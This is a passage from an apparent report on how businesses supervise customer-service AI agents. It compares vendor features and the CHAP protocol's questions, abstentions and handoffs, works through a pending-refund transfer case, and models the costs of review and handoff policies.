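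Cresta (2025) announced a similar product, in which an AI agent can ask a supervisor for help when a customer wants a fee waived or an exception to a contract. The supervisor can advise the AI agent or send the customer a message through it. The supervisor can also pause the AI agent, write to the customer directly for several turns and then hand the chat back. Pausing the AI agent this way is a temporary handoff, because the supervisor is responsible for the next reply while it is paused.

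A message sent through the AI agent doesn't give the customer a person to talk to, and she may not realise that a person wrote it. Such a message would probably not satisfy Spain's customer-service law, which requires the employee to identify themselves.

Cresta promises fewer escalations but gives no figures. Cresta's *Designing the AI Agent Supervision Experience* is more useful to a buyer than that promise because it lists what can go wrong. Requests may keep arriving when every supervisor is busy, a supervisor may accept one and not respond, or nobody may be online. Cresta's designers compare the problem to matching passengers with drivers. They say their system handles it but don't explain what happens in each case.

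GetVocal, a French competitor, says its AI agent can request guidance or validation of a sensitive action. The company's announcement doesn't specify whether the software holds the action until someone answers. If it does, validation would be employee approval. GetVocal also calls its product the "only solution" that lets supervisors oversee and collaborate with AI agents in real time, although Cresta and ASAPP describe similar functions. The trade publication Smart Customer Service reported the launch, but its article mostly repeats the announcement, so it isn't independent evidence.

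### Questions, abstentions and handoffs in CHAP

The proposed *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* uses different messages for a quick question, a refusal to decide and a transfer of work, so a company's software can treat each one differently.

A quick question, or "whisper", has a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. For the customer with the missing parcel, the AI agent could ask an employee, "Refund or replacement?" If the default were "refund", an employee who missed the deadline would in effect have agreed to pay. In a CHAP example about parental leave, the default is "needs-case-by-case", which leaves the matter open. A shop should choose a similar default for anything that involves money.

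When an AI agent abstains, it passes a decision to a person and gives a reason. An abstention has no default answer. CHAP records it separately from a timeout or a failure, so the shop can tell whether the AI agent recognised its limits or crashed.

A handoff in CHAP moves active work to another person or AI agent, along with its status, the next action, any obstacles and the policy limits that apply. The recipient has to accept the handoff, which need not involve a customer. In one example, a support manager going off shift warns the next team that an AI agent's draft reply quotes an outdated shipping policy and must not be approved as it stands. Approvers could leave a similar note about a suspicious refund.

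CHAP's designers at the company Brightbeam AI have published working software but no comparison with ordinary practice. They acknowledge that badly designed reviews could overburden people or encourage them to approve things without thinking.

### Where these arrangements fit

The six points that separate a handoff from an approval also show what each of these arrangements leaves out.

| | Monitoring with flags | Guidance | Validation request | Quick question | Abstention |
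|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | Live transcripts, some of them flagged | A question with its context | One sensitive action | A question with fixed answers | A decision and the reason for declining it |
| What happens to the AI agent | It keeps working | It waits but keeps the conversation | It keeps the conversation, but the action may not be blocked | It waits until the deadline | It leaves the decision to someone else |
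| Who does the work afterwards | The AI agent, unless the supervisor transfers the chat | Usually the AI agent | The AI agent | The AI agent | Whoever the company assigns |
| Who the person is | A supervisor | A supervisor or helper | A supervisor or operator | A chosen employee or team | Someone with the authority to decide |
| What triggers the step | The model's judgement, a monitoring rule or the supervisor's own reading | An instruction or the model's judgement | A request from the AI agent | An ambiguity the AI agent notices | Missing evidence, conflicting policies or a limit on authority |
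| When it ends | When the supervisor stops watching or transfers the chat | At the answer, a transfer or a time limit | When the person answers | At the answer or the default | When the person decides |

Monitoring can catch problems that the AI agent would never report, but a supervisor also spends time on chats that turn out fine. Guidance takes a person's time only when the AI agent asks for help, and ASAPP says one helper can assist several conversations at once. But the customer is waiting, so the helper has to interrupt other work, while the employee who reviews the night's refunds can choose when to start. If the guidance fails, a rep has to read a chat that the helper has already read.

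A quick question may take only seconds to answer, but it gives the employee too little information to judge a large refund. A validation request takes as much attention as any other approval and is just as prone to approval fatigue. An abstention takes more effort because the person has to work out the answer instead of checking a proposal, but it avoids showing them a doubtful answer that they might accept without checking.

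### A refund awaiting approval when the customer asks for a person

Suppose the AI agent requests approval for the $1,840 refund at 2:58 p.m., and the customer asks for a person at 3:00. The chat goes to a rep, but the request stays on the approver's screen. At 3:04 the rep promises the customer a replacement. At 3:05 the approver, who hasn't heard about the replacement, clicks "Approve".

In a system that saves the run, the AI agent could now resume, issue the refund and try to write to a customer who is talking to someone else. In the design with two Salesforce flows, the second flow pays the refund without the AI agent. If the software discarded the run at the transfer, the refund isn't paid, but the approver thinks it was.

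The rep should own the request once he accepts the chat, because he is now responsible for what the shop tells the customer. He should receive the approver's answer and be able to withdraw the request, but not approve it, since a transfer doesn't raise his refund limit. Even a rep who is allowed to refund $2,000 should withdraw the AI agent's request before issuing a refund himself, or the shop may pay twice.

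For this customer, holding the pending refund at the transfer works better than cancelling it. The approver can still decide, but the software doesn't pay until the rep confirms that she wants the money. She may want a person only because she is tired of waiting, and cancelling would send her refund to the back of the approver's queue. Cancelling every pending action would be simpler, and it suits actions that the rep can easily propose again.

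In Salesforce, the outbound flow is a good place to start the hold, because it runs both when the AI agent escalates and when a supervisor clicks "Transfer to Rep". The developer should put the hold on the branch that routes the chat to a queue or rep. Otherwise, a failed transfer would freeze the refund while the AI agent is still handling the conversation.

| Status when the chat moves | What the software should do | What the rep can tell the customer |
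|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Hold any payment | A colleague is reviewing the refund, and she can still choose a replacement |
| Approved but not paid | Hold the payment until the rep confirms it | The refund can go out now if she still wants it |
| Sent to the payment company | Show the amount and block a second refund | The money is on its way |
| Rejected | Pass on the reason and keep the refund blocked | Why the shop refused, and what it can offer |
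| Expired | Mark it as undecided | Nobody has made a decision yet |

The payment system should check the request's status immediately before it sends money, and lock the request while it does so in case the rep withdraws it at the same moment. A related rule in CHAP requires the software to save a change of status and the record of that change together. CHAP also has commands to pause, cancel or replace a task. Replacing would suit a refund request that the rep corrects from $1,840 to $1,800. CHAP lets the company decide when to use these commands.

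Until a rep accepts the chat, someone else has to be responsible for the request, and that could be the refunds supervisor. If the approver approves the refund before a rep is free, an automatic message could let the customer take it immediately or stay in the queue. If the chat closes first, the request should move to a case assigned to an employee.

The rep's handoff record needs an entry such as "Refund of $1,840 requested at 2:58, on hold, with the refunds team until 3:58. Customer has been told." If the entry doesn't say whether the customer knows about the request, the rep might mention a refund the customer has never heard of, and the customer could take it as a promise. The approver also needs a notice that a rep has taken over and may be arranging a replacement.

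ServiceNow's *In-product trigger for agentic AI in Customer Service Management* describes a screen that could help with this. It shows every AI workflow connected to a record, along with each one's status and the information it still needs, and lets employees cancel a workflow. The feature is off by default.

### What the two safeguards cost together

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 refund requests a month and 6 per cent of them are wrong. A wrong refund costs $400 on average, so the shop loses $24,000 a month (60 × $400) if nobody checks.

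Each review costs $3 of an employee's time, and reviewers prevent 80 per cent of the loss in the requests they see. The shop can review every request or only the 200 largest, which account for 60 per cent of the loss.

| | No review | 200 largest | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing | $0 | $600 | $3,000 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | $0 | $2,880 | $4,800 |
| Errors in requests nobody reviews | $24,000 | $9,600 | $0 |
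| Total | $24,000 | $13,080 | $7,800 |

The general formula is

cost of approvals = *r* × *n* + *L* × (1 − *s* × *c*),

where *r* is the cost of a review, *n* the number of reviews, *L* the loss without any review, *s* the share of that loss in the reviewed requests and *c* the catch rate. For the 200 largest, this gives 3 × 200 + 24,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = $13,080.

Reviewing everything is cheaper by $5,280, but it also means five times as many requests. Suppose the extra work lowers the catch rate of full review, while employees who see only the 200 largest still catch 80 per cent. The two policies cost the same when

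3,000 + 24,000 × (1 − *c*) = 13,080,

which gives *c* = 0.58. If full review catches less than 58 per cent, reviewing only the largest requests is cheaper.

Approvals don't help customers who are stuck on a problem that doesn't involve a refund. Suppose there are 150 such conversations a month. Each costs the shop $60 in lost business if the AI agent keeps it, or $8 if a rep takes over and solves the problem. Leaving all of them with the agent costs $9,000 a month, and handing them all over costs $1,200.

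| | No handoffs | All 150 handed over |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $33,000 | $25,200 |
| Review of the 200 largest | $22,080 | $14,280 |
| Review of all 1,000 | $16,800 | $9,000 |

In practice, some customers who need a rep won't get one, some reps won't be able to help, and some customers will be transferred needlessly. Let *M* be the number of conversations that need a person, *b* the loss from each unsolved one and *h* the cost of a handoff. The AI agent transfers a share *t* of them, reps solve a share *q* of those, and there are *F* needless transfers. Then

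cost of handoffs = *b* × *M* × (1 − *t* × *q*) + *h* × (*t* × *M* + *F*).

The shop's total is the sum of the two formulas. With *t* and *q* equal to 1 and no needless transfers, the second formula gives the $1,200 above. If the AI agent transfers only 80 per cent of the customers who need a rep, the cost rises to $2,760.

The 58 per cent threshold depends heavily on the assumption that people review better when they have less to review, but Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they had fewer decisions to make. If poor information on the screen lowers both catch rates equally, full review remains cheaper until the rate falls below 25 per cent. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers who saw only a short description stopped 45 per cent of the unsafe actions. At that rate, reviewing everything would cost $16,200, while reviewing only the largest would cost $18,120. The shop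 would therefore do better to improve the screen than to cut the number of reviews.

The result also depends on the cost of a review and the share of the loss that comes from the largest refunds. Even with both catch rates at 80 per cent, reviewing only those refunds would be cheaper if they accounted for more than 87.5 per cent of the loss or if a review cost more than $9.60. The shop can estimate both figures from its own records.

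The example also leaves out valid refunds that reviewers reject by mistake. If they rejected 5 per cent of them, reviewing every refund would turn away about 37 more honest customers a month than reviewing only the largest. Each mistake would have to cost the shop about $140 to cancel out the $5,280 advantage. That is unlikely for a small refund, but possible if the customer never comes back.

Handoffs are less sensitive to mistakes because $60 is much more than $8. The shop could needlessly transfer 975 other customers before losing the $7,800 that the 150 handoffs save, provided it had enough reps to take the chats. Even if reps solved only one problem in seven, the handoffs would pay for themselves.

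Consulting a supervisor before every handoff, at $4 per consultation, would reduce the cost further only if more than half of the consultations made the handoff unnecessary.

The $60 is also the hardest figure to measure, because customers who leave after a bad chat rarely tell the shop what they would have bought. If the true loss were below $8, these handoffs would cost more than they saved, but a law such as Spain's could still require the shop to offer them.
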